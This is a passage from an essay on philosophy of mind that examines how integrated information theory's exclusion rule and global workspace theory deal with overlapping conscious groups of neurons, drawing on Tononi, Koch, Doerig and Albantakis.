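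The large network argument applies the same puzzle to the brain. If ten neurons can be conscious, a brain of more than ten billion neurons could contain a billion separate conscious groups, not counting those that overlap. Doerig and colleagues say a theorist must then either give a non-arbitrary rule for which group is conscious or deny that consciousness is unified. They raise the same problem for workspace theory, because billions of small parts of the brain have the structure of a workspace.

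Some researchers deny that consciousness is unified. Konstantinos Moutoussis and Semir Zeki argued that the brain may hold several consciousnesses at once, because people perceive an object's colour and motion at slightly different moments. But this would give far fewer than a billion consciousnesses, and each is of something the person reports experiencing, such as colour or motion.

Introspection doesn't rule out a billion conscious parts in one brain. If a small group of neurons in someone's brain had its own faint experience, she wouldn't feel it, just as she doesn't feel what the person next to her feels. Her experience would still seem unified to her. So the large network argument doesn't show that the theories contradict anything people observe. The difficulty it raises is that theorists who accept all these conscious parts must explain why the person who speaks is one of them and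 not another.

Accepting that small networks are conscious would also change what we can conclude from masking experiments. Tononi and Koch think that some of the sophisticated processing people perform without awareness might be conscious to a smaller group of neurons in the same brain, though some of it might run through circuits without loops. If so, when a student rated a masked word 0, some part of her brain may have experienced the word without being able to report it. "Unconscious" would mean only that the experience wasn't available to the part of the brain that answers questions. Researchers who compare seen with unseen words would be comparing experiences people can report with experiences they can't, and would lose some of their evidence about what makes processing conscious.

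### Only the maximum counts

Integrated information theory holds that among overlapping groups, only the one with the highest phi, its measure of integrated information, is conscious. Tononi and Koch call this rule exclusion, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a ban on counting consciousness twice. Two neurons connected in a loop can therefore be conscious in a dish, but they have no experience of their own when they are part of a larger group with a higher phi.

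In one example from Tononi and Koch, five small groups interact. Each has a phi of 0.19, while the larger system that contains them has only 0.03, so on their theory each group has a tiny experience and the larger system has none. By the same reasoning, two people in conversation remain two minds, and the United States has no experience beyond that of its citizens.

Integrated information theory also answers the puzzle about the two systems of three neurons. While the connections between them are weak, each system has a higher phi than the whole, and there are two experiences. If the connections become strong enough for the whole to have a higher phi than either system, the two experiences become one. Tononi and Koch predict that if traffic along the roughly 200 million fibres joining the two halves of the brain were gradually reduced, at some point a tiny further reduction would split one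 mind into two.

They defend the rule partly by introspection. An experience has definite borders, so when someone sees a blue book, she doesn't also have a second experience of the same book without the colour, or one that includes her blood pressure. But she would say the same if another group of neurons were having the second experience, since she couldn't feel it. Their case therefore depends mostly on their other reason, that positing one experience is simpler than positing many overlapping ones that make no further difference.

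The rule also has the odd consequence that a pair of neurons can lose its consciousness without changing internally, if it becomes part of a group with a higher phi. Whether the pair is conscious therefore depends partly on its neighbours, although Tononi and Koch say that consciousness is an intrinsic property of a system.

Doerig and colleagues call the theory's criterion for consciousness at least partly arbitrary, because measures other than phi also fit its starting assumptions and give very different results. With a different measure, a different group could have the maximum value. Tononi and Koch concede that no one has proven that their assumptions about experience lead to only one set of physical requirements. Tononi's group has also revised the definition of phi several times.

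Doerig and colleagues' second objection is less successful. They say that a whole system always has at least as much phi as any of its parts, so the theory might imply that only the universe is conscious. But in the example of the five small groups, the whole has less phi than each part. They also ask how near two groups must be to compete. On Tononi and Koch's account, distance doesn't matter, because groups exclude each other only when they share elements.

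Applying the rule to a real brain is a bigger problem. Finding phi requires comparing the ways of dividing a system, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Koch's figure of 10^467 ways to divide the 302 neurons of a tiny worm. Nobody can calculate which group of neurons in a human brain has the most phi. The theory predicts that a person's experience belongs to one large group with far more phi than any other, but researchers can test this only indirectly.

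Albantakis points out that workspace theory has no rule for workspaces that overlap or contain one another. The theory would need one even for small networks. Suppose someone extends the five-unit workspace to ten lights, each with its own module and workspace unit, all connected to the same limb. Any two or more of the lights, with their units and the limb, form a group with the same design as the original. This network of 21 units contains 1,013 such groups, and the published conditions don't specify whether one of them is conscious or all of them are.

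A workspace theorist could reply that a small network's workspace isn't global, because only the workspace that reaches the most modules is. But two people in conversation make their thoughts available to each other, and so to more modules than either has alone. If the largest workspace always won, they might count as one mind for as long as they talked. The theorist could answer that speech is too slow, or that ignition does not spread from one brain to another. To apply that answer to small networks, she would have to say how fast or how strong the connections within a workspace must be.
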